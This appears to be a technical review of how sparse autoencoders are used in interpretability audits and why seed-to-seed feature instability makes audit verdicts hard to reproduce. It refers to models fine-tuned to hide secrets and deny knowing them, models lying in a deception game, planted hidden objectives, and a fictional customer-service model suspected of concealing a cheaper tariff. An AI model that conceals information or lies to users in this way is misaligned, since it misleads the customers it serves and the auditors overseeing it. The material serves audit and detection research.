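# Shared Reference Dictionaries and Fixed Protocols for Reproducible Interpretability Audits

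## How an audit gets from a sparse dictionary to a verdict

In an interpretability audit, a team inspects an AI model's internal workings and then makes a judgement about the model, for example that it has a hidden objective or has information it denies having. Ordinary tests cover only what the model writes, while an interpretability audit also covers the numbers the model computes to produce its answer. Auditors often read these numbers with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rewrite them as a sum of a few directions.

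Two SAEs that differ only in the random numbers they start training from learn partly different directions. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that a direction from one run had on average about a 75% chance of a close match in another. Auditors name these directions, choose among them and draw conclusions from them, so two competent teams can examine the same model and report opposite findings. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) goes as far as to say that agreement between two auditors is what makes an audit worth commissioning.

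### Activations and the sparse autoencoder

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer, the model represents the token as a list of numbers called an activation vector. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (Wu and Che, 2026) examined models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, whose activation vectors have 3,584 or 4,096 numbers. Much of the work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) takes these vectors from the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads from and adds to.

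Single neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, which *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) describes as a central obstacle for the field. Taking one neuron at a time and asking what makes its number large therefore often fails. If a neuron's number rises for both recipes and court rulings, an auditor learns little from seeing it rise.

An SAE rests on a different guess, that each vector is a sum of a few meaningful directions out of a very large stock. In the notation of Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, lightly adapted, the first line below is the encoder and the second is the decoder:

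$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma\left(\mathbf{W}_{\mathrm{enc}}\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\mathrm{enc}}\right)$$

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the activation vector, with $n$ numbers. The encoder multiplies it by a matrix $\mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}}$, adds a list of offsets $\mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}$ and applies $\sigma$, a function that sets nearly all of the results to zero. This gives the sparse code $\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})$, a list of $M$ numbers, where $M$ is much larger than $n$. The decoder multiplies the code by a second matrix $\mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}$ and adds offsets $\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$ to give $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$, the rebuilt vector. Column $i$ of $\mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction $\mathbf{d}_i$, so the decoder scales each active direction by its entry in the code and adds the scaled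 directions and the offsets together. The $M$ directions make up the dictionary. A feature is one direction together with the rule for when and how strongly it activates.

Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to make this loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,P(\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}))$$

The first term is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. $P$ is a penalty on codes that are not sparse, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The loss does not measure whether the directions are readable, and researchers discovered afterwards that many of them are. Two dictionaries with quite different directions can have the same loss.

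Four sparsity rules recur in the literature:

- ReLU with an L1 penalty sets negative values to zero and uses the sum of the activations as $P$.
- TopK keeps the $k$ largest activations for each token and sets the rest to zero.
- BatchTopK, which *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) introduced, keeps the $B \times k$ largest activations across a batch of $B$ tokens, so that some tokens get more features than others, and switches to a fixed threshold after training.
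- JumpReLU gives every feature its own learned threshold and zeroes whatever falls below it; in Gemma Scope its penalty $P$ is the number of active features.

Whoever trains the SAE must also choose the dictionary width $M$ and the number of active features per token, either directly or through $\lambda$. Gerasimov and colleagues mostly used 16,384 features with 64 active. Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs with widths from about 16,000 to about a million, and they note that the field has no agreed measure of a good SAE. A team therefore has no standard score to justify choosing one width over another.

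### The steps of an audit

Larkspur is a fictional chat model that answers customers' questions for an electricity supplier. The supplier suspects that fine-tuning has taught Larkspur to avoid mentioning a cheaper tariff. It hires two teams, A and B, to determine whether Larkspur represents that it is concealing something when it leaves the tariff out of a reply. The omission alone would not show this, because Larkspur might lack information about the tariff.

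The teams first choose a model version and a layer. For the Claude Mythos Preview system card (2026), Anthropic trained an SAE on one layer about two thirds of the way through the network, while Wu and Che read the residual stream at 60% of the depth. Neither figure follows from a theory. The version also matters. Anthropic analysed early snapshots and warns that their behaviour may not fully represent the final model's. Teams A and B both use the released version of Larkspur and read the residual stream at two thirds of its depth.

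Next they need a dictionary, which they can download or train. Their dictionaries could differ in training data, sparsity rule, width and seed (the number that fixes the random choices of a training run). Each Larkspur team trains a TopK dictionary with 16,384 features, 64 of them active per token, on the same text. Their choices differ only in the seed, which is 1 for Team A and 2 for Team B.

The teams then choose the prompt set, which determines whether there is anything to find. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, fine-tuned models to hold a secret, such as the user's gender, and to deny knowing it. When a prompt asked for the secret outright, the model could refuse without using the secret, and then its activations held no trace of it. Prompts on everyday subjects avoided this problem because the secret shaped the answer. The teams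 must also specify whether they will read the tokens of the question, the tokens of the reply, or the last token before the reply. Both Larkspur teams use 100 questions to which the cheaper tariff is a good answer and 100 questions about other things, and they read the tokens of the reply.

A few hundred prompts will activate thousands of features, so the teams have to select. Cywiński and colleagues ranked each feature $j$ by

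$$\text{score}(j) = \left(\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{i \in T} a_j(i)\right)\cdot \log\frac{1}{\rho_j}$$

where $T$ is the set of chosen tokens, $a_j(i)$ is the feature's activation at token $i$, and $\rho_j$ is the share of tokens in a large body of text on which the feature is active. The logarithm favours rare features. With natural logarithms, a feature that is active on one token in 10,000 has its average multiplied by 9.2, and one active on every tenth token by only 2.3. Anthropic worked the other way round, from a list of concepts fixed in advance (deception and reward hacking among them), and used contrastive pairs, texts that differ in whether the concept is present, to find the matching features. It then added features that its staff had noticed while reading transcripts, which is sensible practice in an investigation but is just the sort of step that a second team could not repeat from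 a written rule. The Larkspur teams use contrastive pairs and keep the one feature that best separates them.

The selected features need labels, short descriptions that usually come from another language model after it has read the texts on which a feature activates most. Wu and Che treat these labels as hypotheses, with reason. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) had language models play a game that rewarded lying, and examined released SAE features whose labels referred to deception. Features labeled "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" did not activate in most of the lies, while one labeled "secrecy in interactions" activated reliably. Teams searching the labels for "secrecy" and for "deception" would therefore have come away with different impressions. The sample was small, and the paper calls its results preliminary.

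Labels can also mislead auditors. When Claude Mythos Preview wrote about "performing contentment", Anthropic saw features for fake smiles and hidden struggle activate, but judged that they might reflect only the words in the replies. Even a feature with an accurate label can miss cases because a narrower feature activates instead, which researchers call absorption. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) advises auditors to check how many true cases a feature catches before they rely on it.

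The team tests whether a feature affects the model's replies by ablating it or steering with it. Ablation subtracts the feature's contribution (its activation times its direction) from the activation vector. Steering adds a chosen multiple of the direction. The team then compares the replies with and without the change and checks that unrelated replies stay the same. The two teams could differ on how strong to make the intervention and what result would count as confirmation. Anthropic's staff strongly amplified a feature for unsafe and risky code at a point where the model had been searching for credentials, and it searched less, often because it stopped and refused. An auditor who expected amplification to produce more of the behaviour would have read this as a failed test. DeLeeuw and colleagues turned more than 100 deception-related features up and down, and the model kept lying, although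 the same tool could stop it from mentioning bananas.

The last two choices are a threshold and a decision rule. Anthropic flagged a transcript when a feature's highest activation reached the 99th percentile of a calibration set. It then grouped the flagged transcripts, discarded groups where the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction, and reviewed the most worrying ones by hand. This produced a set of cases for human attention, not a yes-or-no verdict on the model. A verdict requires a further rule, based on a definition of the behavior being audited. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) includes a lie-detection audit that uses trained classifiers instead of SAEs. It counts a reply as a lie when the system prompt told the model to deceive and the model got wrong a statement that it otherwise gets right, so Larkspur's silence about a tariff would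 not count.

The Larkspur teams agree on their rule beforehand. The verdict is yes if the selected feature passes the 99th percentile on at least 20 of the 100 tariff questions and ablating it makes at least 10 more replies mention the cheaper tariff. The results below are invented for this example.

| | Team A (seed 1) | Team B (seed 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Label of the selected feature | withholding information from the listener | confidential documents and passwords |
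| Tariff questions above the threshold | 34 of 100 | 11 of 100 |
| Replies that mention the tariff, before and after ablation | 3, then 21 | 3, then 4 |
| Verdict | yes | no |

Real teams would differ on more than a seed. Mahale measured the effect of varying many choices at once, though he studied circuits (the parts of a network that supposedly produce a behaviour), not SAE features. He ran 15,840 combinations of published settings on GPT-2 small, an early and small language model, for one simple task, and turned each resulting circuit into a standard statement about how the model works. Two combinations drawn at random gave different statements 73.2% of the time. Of the two most common statements, one placed the behaviour in the early layers and the other in the late layers. Fixing the most influential choice, the evaluation metric, still left 59.4% of pairs in disagreement. Fixing the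 seed changed almost nothing, but the seed only decided which prompts entered the evaluation, so this tells us little about SAE training. More than half of the combinations also produced no circuit, and those that did were heavily skewed towards one metric. The 73.2% figure should not be applied to SAE audits, though it is probably true there too that standardising one choice may leave most of the disagreement in place.

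### Reproduction, replication and validity

The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) distinguishes reproducibility, which is getting consistent results from the same data, code and steps, from replicability, which is getting consistent results across studies that ask the same question with their own data. The definition of replicability has to be broadened somewhat for audits, because two teams may use the same model and even the same prompts but different dictionaries.

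Reproduction means getting the same output again from the same artefacts and steps. If Team A sends its dictionary, prompts and code to an outsider, and the outsider also counts 34 questions above the threshold, the outsider has reproduced the result. This rules out slips and undocumented settings, but it has no bearing on Team B's count of 11.

Replication means getting the same answer with a new dictionary, new analysis choices or a new team. Team B tried to replicate Team A's verdict and failed. A failed replication does not show which team is wrong, or whether either is. Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory accounts of one mechanism in a neural network. A third study later found that both were partly right and that their methods had made their results incomparable.

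A verdict is valid if it is true of the model. Nobody knows the truth about Larkspur, so agreement between A and B cannot establish validity. Researchers therefore test methods on models built with a known answer. Wu and Che planted hidden objectives in two models, one of them a habit of promoting a fictional dessert brand, and checked whether their method ranked the planted mechanism first. Cywiński and colleagues gave SAE output from models trained on a secret to a second language model, which had to guess the secret. In most settings it guessed better than from the transcript alone, and the gain largely vanished when the output came from the original model without the secret. Such tests can make a method look better than it is. In an earlier draft, the same researchers had trained two of their three kinds of model on the secret without mixing in unrelated chat. This left such strong traces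 in the activations that the internal methods looked unrealistically good for one of the two.

Teams can also agree on something false. If two teams had audited the game-playing models of DeLeeuw and colleagues with the same released dictionary and trusted the feature labels that mention deception, both would have found most of those features inactive and reported no sign of deception, even though the models were lying in the transcript.

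Four measures could narrow the gap between Team A and Team B. Both teams could use a reference dictionary, a released, fixed dictionary that many auditors use instead of training their own. They could pin the seed, so that Team B's training run makes the same random choices as Team A's. They could publish the whole training configuration, from the data to the sparsity rule, so that anyone can train a comparable dictionary from a fresh seed. Or each team could train an ensemble of dictionaries from many seeds and keep only the consensus features, those that recur in a stated share of them. We can compare these measures by what they make repeatable, whether they bring independent verdicts together, whether they make the shared verdict more likely to be true, and how much compute they take. A measure can bring verdicts together without making them more likely to be true. If the supplier had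 given both teams the same dictionary, they would have agreed about Larkspur, but their answer would have been yes with Team A's dictionary and no with Team B's.

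## Matching features between two training runs

The supplier now has a yes from Team A and a no from Team B, and wants to know why. Team B may have overlooked the feature that Team A selected, "withholding information from the listener", or Team B's dictionary may not contain it. To find out, someone has to match the features of one dictionary to those of the other, and the result depends partly on the matching method.

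Features from two training runs cannot be matched by their position in the dictionary. The training loss favours no particular order, so two runs that learned identical features would still store them in different orders. Paulo and Belrose (2025) illustrate the problem in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. Shuffling the rows of a trained SAE's encoder matrix and rearranging the columns of its decoder matrix to match leaves its features and outputs unchanged, but comparing it with the original by position would find hardly any agreement.

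### From a cosine matrix to pairs

Every common method starts by scaling each feature's direction to length 1 and computing the decoder cosine between every feature of the first dictionary and every feature of the second. For the two Larkspur dictionaries, this gives a 16,384 by 16,384 table, or about 268 million cosines. The methods differ in how they choose pairs from this table.

The simplest takes the largest cosine in each row, the nearest match. Gerasimov and colleagues count a feature as present in another run if its nearest match has a cosine of at least 0.7. To estimate a reappearance probability, they train $N+1$ SAEs that differ only in the seed, choose one as the anchor and compute, for each of its features $i$,

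$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[\max_j \cos\left(\mathbf{d}_i^{(0)}, \mathbf{d}_j^{(k)}\right) \geq 0.7\right]$$

which is the share of the other $N$ runs that contain a match. Several anchor features may have the same nearest match, so this is a many-to-one method.

The alternative allows each feature only one partner. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine similarity. Its running time grows with the cube of the number of features. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) needed a few hours on a multi-core processor to compare two dictionaries of 65,536 features.

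The two methods can disagree. Suppose each Larkspur team had only three features, A1 is the "withholding information" feature, and the cosines are as follows (the numbers are invented).

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| A3 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.80 |

Nearest match pairs A1 with B1 (0.95), A2 also with B1 (0.90), and A3 with B3 (0.80). All three pairs pass the 0.7 threshold.

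There are six one-to-one pairings. Pairing A1 with B1, A2 with B2 and A3 with B3 gives a total of 0.95 + 0.30 + 0.80 = 2.05. Pairing A1 with B2, A2 with B1 and A3 with B3 gives 0.60 + 0.90 + 0.80 = 2.30, and none of the other four exceeds 1.40. The Hungarian algorithm therefore assigns A1 to B2, at 0.60. Moving from B1 to B2 lowers A1's score by 0.35, but it would lower A2's by 0.60. Only A2 and A3 now pass the threshold. A1 fails even though its score of 0.95 with B1 is the highest of any pair.

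To check whether a particular feature exists in the other dictionary, an auditor should therefore look at its nearest match. One-to-one matching is better for comparing whole dictionaries, because nearest match would use B1 twice and would not show that B2 has no close counterpart in Team A's dictionary. The result of nearest match also depends on which dictionary the analyst starts from. The average of the largest cosines is 0.88 starting from Team A's dictionary and 0.78 starting from Team B's.

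The choice of matching method may matter less with real dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs of 32,768 features on Pythia 160M, a small language model, and found that most features had the same cosine similarity under both methods. The share of features above the threshold barely changed.

Paulo and Belrose use a stricter rule that also compares the features' rows in the encoder matrix, which largely determine when the features activate. They run the Hungarian algorithm once on the decoder directions and once on the encoder rows, and count a feature as shared only if both matchings give it the same partner and both cosines are at least 0.7. In this pair of SAEs, 42% of the features qualified. Where the two matchings disagreed, the cosines were usually low anyway.

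*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports three measures: the average nearest cosine, the share of features whose nearest cosine exceeds 0.7, and the share that meets the stricter rule. Reporting all three is helpful because published figures for "the overlap between seeds" may refer to any of them.

A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, which is not especially close. The best argument for using it as a threshold is that Paulo and Belrose found two clusters of cosines, one of features with a close counterpart and one of features with a more or less unrelated partner, so a cut between the clusters makes sense. Their example labels fit this, since both labels described percent signs in a pair with a cosine of 0.75, while in a pair at 0.44 one label described abbreviations in legal citations and the other punctuation marks. However,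 they picked the examples partly for how well the labels scored, so these pairs illustrate the threshold but don't validate it.

### The mean correlation coefficient

A single number for the whole comparison avoids the threshold. Song and colleagues proposed the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC) in 2025. For two dictionaries of $M$ features each, it is

$$\text{PW-MCC} = \frac{1}{M}\,\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left|\cos\left(\mathbf{d}_i, \mathbf{d}'_{\pi(i)}\right)\right|$$

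where $\pi$ ranges over all one-to-one pairings, so that the Hungarian algorithm supplies the maximum. The coefficient is 1 if the two dictionaries are identical up to the order, length and sign of their directions. In the example above it is 2.30 / 3, or 0.77.

The absolute value makes two exactly opposite directions count as a perfect match. In an SAE whose activations cannot be negative, such features push the activation vector in opposite directions, so an auditor would not want to treat them as the same feature. The abbreviation MCC can also cause confusion, because *Beyond SAEs* (2026) uses it for a different quantity, "mean coefficient correlation", which measures whether matched features have similar activations across inputs.

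A low PW-MCC does not show that either dictionary is wrong. Song and colleagues built artificial data from 80 known directions and trained SAEs with 160 features on it. The coefficient was 0.95 between the learned features and the true directions, but only 0.77 between seeds. With more features than true directions, several learned features could fit one true direction about equally well, and the runs settled on different ones. With 80 features for 800 true directions, the coefficients fell to 0.75 against the true directions and 0.60 between seeds. An auditor of a real model does not know the number of true directions, if there is such a number, and so cannot tell which case applies. A high coefficient does not establish validity either, because, as Song and colleagues warn, highly consistent dictionaries can still produce plausible but unfaithful explanations.

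### Random baselines

Random directions also have nearest matches, and how good these are depends on the number of dimensions. If one dictionary consists of $M$ random directions in $n$ dimensions, the best cosine that a given direction finds there averages at most about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln M}{n}}$$

With 16,384 random features, the nearest match has an expected cosine similarity of about 0.07 in 4,096 dimensions and 0.39 in 128 dimensions. A score of 0.4 would therefore be strong evidence of agreement in a large language model but almost no evidence in a toy model. One-to-one matching has a different baseline from nearest match, so the analyst has to measure it by running the same matching procedure on random dictionaries of the same shape.

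Matching scores differed widely between two applications outside language models. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) reports a mean matched cosine of 0.724, against 0.034 for its random baseline. *Sparse Autoencoders as Implicit Diversification Regularisers for Cross-Sectional Cryptocurrency Returns* (2026) reports a mean of 0.13, against a baseline of 0.117. All 50 pairs of seeds in the cryptocurrency work scored above the highest of 500 random draws, so the difference was not due to chance, but the best single match among 3,200 reached only 0.23. Scores need to beat the random baseline, but doing so does not show that the features match.

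Two teams that monitor only reconstruction loss could each stop training at a respectable value and have dictionaries about as similar as random ones. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that in runs with limited compute, reconstruction can look finished while the similarity between decoders is still within 1.5% of the geometric null, the value for random dictionaries. Longer training increased the agreement between directions, but agreement in when features activate and what they do lagged behind.

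Liu, in *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, measured how far feature matching lags behind reconstruction in a small transformer that does arithmetic modulo 113. Reconstruction levelled off by epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), but the average nearest cosine of TopK dictionaries kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and ended at 0.73, 2.44 times the random value. On Pythia-410M, a language model, dictionaries of several widths reached 4.3 to 4.7 times the random value given enough training. These multiples are hard to compare across models because a cosine cannot exceed 1. The random value in the small transformer was about 0.30, so even identical dictionaries would have scored only 3.3 times random.

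Liu also found that similarity can be misleadingly high. Some training recipes restart features that have stopped activating. These restarts raised similarity to 0.888 at epoch 10, but it then fell below the level of runs without them. Liu attributes the peak to the training procedure, not to anything the dictionaries had learned.

Good scores on other tests cannot replace comparing features between training runs. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared fully trained SAEs with SAEs that had either their directions or their activation patterns fixed at random values. The partly random SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 for predicting known properties from a few features, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing the model's behaviour. If partly random SAEs do this well, readable labels are weak evidence that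 a team's features belong to the model.

### Whether matched features do the same thing

Matching by direction ignores when a feature activates. Two features can add the same direction to different tokens, in which case ablating one changes different parts of the model's computation than ablating the other. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* warns that decoder matching can pair features that are active at unrelated times, so it uses activity over time to choose among candidates with similar directions.

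The choice of matching rule may not matter much for comparing methods on average. *Beyond SAEs* matched features from an image model twice, once by direction and once by how strongly they activated on 50,000 images. The ranking of the methods it compared stayed the same, and the mean decoder cosine for ReLU SAEs was 0.525 when matched by direction and 0.496 when matched by activation. An audit that relies on one feature needs that feature to be matched correctly, which these averages don't show.

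Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested individual pairs by their effects. The models were DINOv2 and SigLIP, two vision encoders, which turn an image into one vector per patch. Li pairs the features of two SAEs with the Hungarian algorithm on decoder cosines. The output test then has three steps:

1. Ablate a feature at one layer, run the later layers and record the change in the encoder's output, $\boldsymbol{\delta}$.
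2. Ablate the feature's match from the other SAE in the same way and record the change $\boldsymbol{\delta}'$.
3. Compute the output error over a set of images that neither SAE trained on:

$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \|\boldsymbol{\delta}' - \boldsymbol{\delta}\|^2}{\sum \|\boldsymbol{\delta}\|^2}$$

A pair passes if the error $\epsilon$ is at most 0.25. If the second ablation has no effect, the error is 1. If it has the same effect at half the size, the error is 0.25, so the pair just passes.

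Li trained five SAEs in each of three settings, sampled 128 features from each SAE, and paired each feature with its match in each of the other four, giving 2,560 pairs per setting.

| Setting | Pairs with encoder and decoder cosines above 0.7 | Pairs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 512 | 304 (12%) |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 1,338 | 1,057 (41%) |
| DINOv2, layer 11, half as many features | 2,016 | 1,790 (70%) |

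Every pair that passed had both cosines above 0.7, but many pairs that met this customary threshold failed, including 208 of 512 on layer 6 of DINOv2. The threshold was therefore useful for ruling pairs out, but it did not reliably show which of the remaining pairs were interchangeable.

The controls indicate that pairs do not pass the test by accident. Li trained SAEs whose decoder directions stayed at their random starting values, and none of the 3,200 pairs into them passed in any setting. Li also shuffled the matches between the trained SAEs, so that each feature got another feature's partner, and none of those 4,608 pairs passed. The most informative check used copies of trained SAEs in which Li had moved the encoder rows from one feature to another but left the decoder directions unchanged. None of the 640 pairs passed, although every pair had a decoder cosine of exactly 1.

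Splitting, where the second SAE spreads one feature over several, explains few of the failures. Li tested this by replacing the single match with a weighted sum of all the second SAE's features, fitted to reproduce what the first feature adds. The number of passes rose only to 345, 1,104 and 1,852. Li chose the bound of 0.25 before measuring these settings. With a bound of 0.1 or 0.5, the share for DINOv2 layer 6 would have been 7.5% or 16.3%.

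Running the later layers for every pair is slow, so Li added a cheaper test that compares only what the two features add at the layer itself. Its error is

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

where $c$ is the decoder cosine, $\rho$ is the cosine between the two features' activations across all tokens, and $r$ is the overall size of the second feature's activations relative to the first's. A pair passes at 0.25 or below. For given $c$ and $\rho$ the error is smallest when $r = c\rho$, where it equals $1 - (c\rho)^2$, so no pair can pass unless $c\rho$ is at least 0.87. Two features with a decoder cosine of 0.7 fail this test even if they activate on exactly the same tokens.

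The layer test predicted the wrong outcome for 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. A rule that used only the encoder and decoder cosines, with thresholds Li had fitted in a separate setting, was wrong for 57 to 86. On layer 6 of DINOv2, the layer test added 0.010 seconds per pair, compared with 1.081 seconds for the output test. Li devised the layer test after scoring the planned comparisons, which would normally be a reason for suspicion, but the test kept its advantage on a second sample of features. It can still miss cases where a small difference at one layer has a larger effect by the end of the network. One pair had a layer error of 0.178 and an output error of 0.451 on images that were not used to select the pair.

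The models tested were not language models, and their SAEs had at most 6,144 features and were trained on 4,000 images, so the pass rates don't estimate the rates for a chat model such as Larkspur. The procedure would still transfer fairly directly. If Team B's dictionary has a real counterpart to Team A's feature, ablating the counterpart should change roughly the same replies as ablating Team A's feature.

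A feature's direction can be exactly right and still have no causal effect. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reports that up to 77% of the features that a degraded SAE apparently recovered were causally inert, compared with 9% for an excellent SAE. Some of the inert features had a cosine similarity of about 1.000 with their match.

### How a threshold changes the status of single features

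A hard threshold can give opposite results for two nearly equal cosines. If A1's nearest match has a cosine of 0.71 in one new run and 0.69 in another, A1 counts as present in the first and absent from the second, though the two matches are about equally good.

In *When can an interpretability claim be trusted?*, Tajfar and Tajfar (2026) ran a tiny experiment to measure how often this can happen. AI agents drafted the preprint's proofs, experiment code and text, and no human mathematician besides the two authors has verified the proofs. The figures below are measurements and do not depend on the proofs.

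They created 384 known directions in 100 dimensions and trained three SAEs of 1,024 features, each from a different seed, on data built from those directions. A known direction counts as recovered if its absolute cosine with some learned direction is above the threshold. This compares learned directions with a known truth rather than comparing two runs, but the threshold works the same way. The highest threshold, 0.927, comes from a formula based on how close together the known directions lie.

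| Seed | Recovered at 0.8 | Recovered at 0.9 | Recovered at 0.927 | Average best cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.7% | 64.1% | 25.0% | 0.902 |
| 1 | 98.2% | 68.8% | 33.1% | 0.907 |
| 2 | 97.4% | 64.3% | 21.9% | 0.901 |

The average best cosine differed by at most 0.0054 between seeds, but at the threshold of 0.927, 55% of the known directions were recovered by only one or two of the three SAEs. Between seeds 0 and 2, 134 directions were recovered with one seed but not the other, yet the total number recovered changed by only 12 because gains and losses mostly cancelled out.

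At a threshold of 0.8, the problem nearly disappears. The three SAEs missed 2.3%, 1.8% and 2.6% of the directions, so at most 6.8% can have changed status between them. The instability arises when many features have cosines close to the threshold. The two clusters that Paulo and Belrose found are important because a cut at 0.7 is fairly harmless if few features lie near it. A team can check this by plotting its own cosines. The same check applies to consensus features, because counting the runs in which a feature recurs requires a definition of a match. If a verdict rests on one feature, the team can report that feature's cosine in every run.

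## How much a dictionary changes with its seed and settings, and why

According to the first published measurements, Team B's dictionary should have contained nearly every feature in Team A's. Later researchers found that two runs shared from 30% to about 75% of their features. This range comes partly from real differences between dictionaries and partly from researchers counting different things.

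### Measured overlap between seeds

Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty on the residual stream of GPT-2 small. They compared two seeds by nearest match and found the dictionaries similar. They trained other SAEs to leave the model's next-token predictions unchanged when the SAE's output replaced the activation vector. Two seeds of these SAEs gave quite different features, so many sets of features could apparently produce the same predictions. The dictionaries were similar again when the loss also rewarded matching the activations in later layers.

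Paulo and Belrose got a much lower figure in 2025, the 42% overlap described earlier. They trained two TopK SAEs on the output of a feedforward block (the part of a layer that processes each token separately) in Pythia 160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. For SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, a model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, the overlap was only 30%.

Paulo and Belrose then trained dictionaries with seven more seeds on Pythia. About 35% of a dictionary's features had no match in any of the other eight. If every feature had the same 42% chance of recurring in each run, only about 1% would have been missing from all eight, so features must differ greatly in how likely they are to recur. The share found in only one run fell slowly as they added seeds. A curve that levels off above zero fitted the decline better than one that doesn't, though nine seeds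 are few to extrapolate from.

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with a different seed and on a billion tokens. This gave them enough runs to estimate each feature's chance of reappearing in another run. They call a feature stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other 95 runs (91 or more) and unstable if it reappears in at most 5% (4 or fewer). They found that 52% of features were stable, 10% were unstable, and 38% were in between.

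When Gerasimov and colleagues varied the training budget from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features fell at first and then levelled off near 8%. The share of stable features kept rising, but more and more slowly.

### Why the headline numbers differ

The 42% from Pythia should be compared with the 75% average reappearance probability from GPT-2, since both give the chance that a feature has a match in one other run. The 52% of features that are stable meet a stricter criterion. Likewise, the 35% of features missing from all eight other runs corresponds roughly to the 10% of features that are unstable.

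The number of seeds also changes what "stable" means. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, report that 64% of features were stable in SAEs for Pythia 70M. That figure is not directly comparable to the 52%, because they trained three seeds and counted a feature as stable if it had a match in both of the other runs. A feature that recurs in 80% of runs passes that test 64% of the time but would almost never turn up in 91 of 95 runs.

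The matching rule explains part of the gap between 42% and 75%, because Paulo and Belrose also required the encoder rows to agree, which can only lower the number of matched features. One-to-one matching does not explain the gap, since Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their analysis with the Hungarian algorithm and got nearly the same set of matched features.

The remaining differences are in the SAEs and the models. The table gives results from Gerasimov and colleagues, who used TopK SAEs with 16,384 features and 64 active per token on layer 7 of GPT-2, except where noted. Variance explained is the share of the variation in the activation vectors that the SAE reconstructs. A dash means they give no figure for that comparison.

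| Setting | Comparison | Unstable | Stable | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsity rule | ReLU with L1, 62 active | 0.3% | 81.0% | 83.3% |
| | JumpReLU, 58 active | 3.4% | 62.0% | 88.4% |
| | TopK, 64 active | 9.8% | 52.2% | 89.2% |
| | BatchTopK, 64 active | 9.7% | 52.3% | 89.2% |
| Active features | TopK, from 32 to 80 | 5.3% to 11.8% | 61.9% to 49.9% | 86.2% to 90.2% |
| Width, from 16,384 to 65,536 | GPT-2, layer 4 | 21.9% to 8.8% | 33.9% to 38.7% | – |
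| | Pythia 160M, layer 7 | 6.2% to 46.8% | 51.3% to 31.6% | – |
| | Gemma 2 2B, layer 18 | 0.5% to 2.0% | 68.1% to 50.9% | – |
| Layer | GPT-2, from layer 4 to 10 | 21.9% to 3.1% | 33.9% to 48.4% | – |
| Model | GPT-2 layer 7 to Gemma 2 2B layer 12 | 8.0% to 1.3% | 44.7% to 56.3% | – |
| Training tokens | From 10 million to 10 billion | falls to about 8% | rises throughout | – |

Differences of a few percentage points in the share of stable or unstable features mean little. For GPT-2 layer 7 with 16,384 features, Gerasimov and colleagues report that 9.8% of features are unstable and 52.2% are stable in one comparison, but 8.0% and 44.7% in another.

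ReLU with L1 was by far the most stable choice, but it was the worst at reconstructing the activations, leaving 16.7% of the variance unexplained, against 10.8% for TopK. JumpReLU offers a better tradeoff. With 93 active features per token, it explained 90.2% of the variance, and 3.8% of its features were unstable. TopK explained the same share with 80 active features, but 11.8% of its features were unstable.

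The sparsity rule is also the most likely reason Braun and colleagues saw so little seed dependence. Paulo and Belrose suggest that earlier SAEs overlapped more because they were smaller and used ReLU. Size is a doubtful explanation here, since Braun and colleagues' SAE started with 46,080 features and still had about 26,000 in use after training. ReLU is a better explanation, because Paulo and Belrose found on GPT-2 that SAEs trained with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs.

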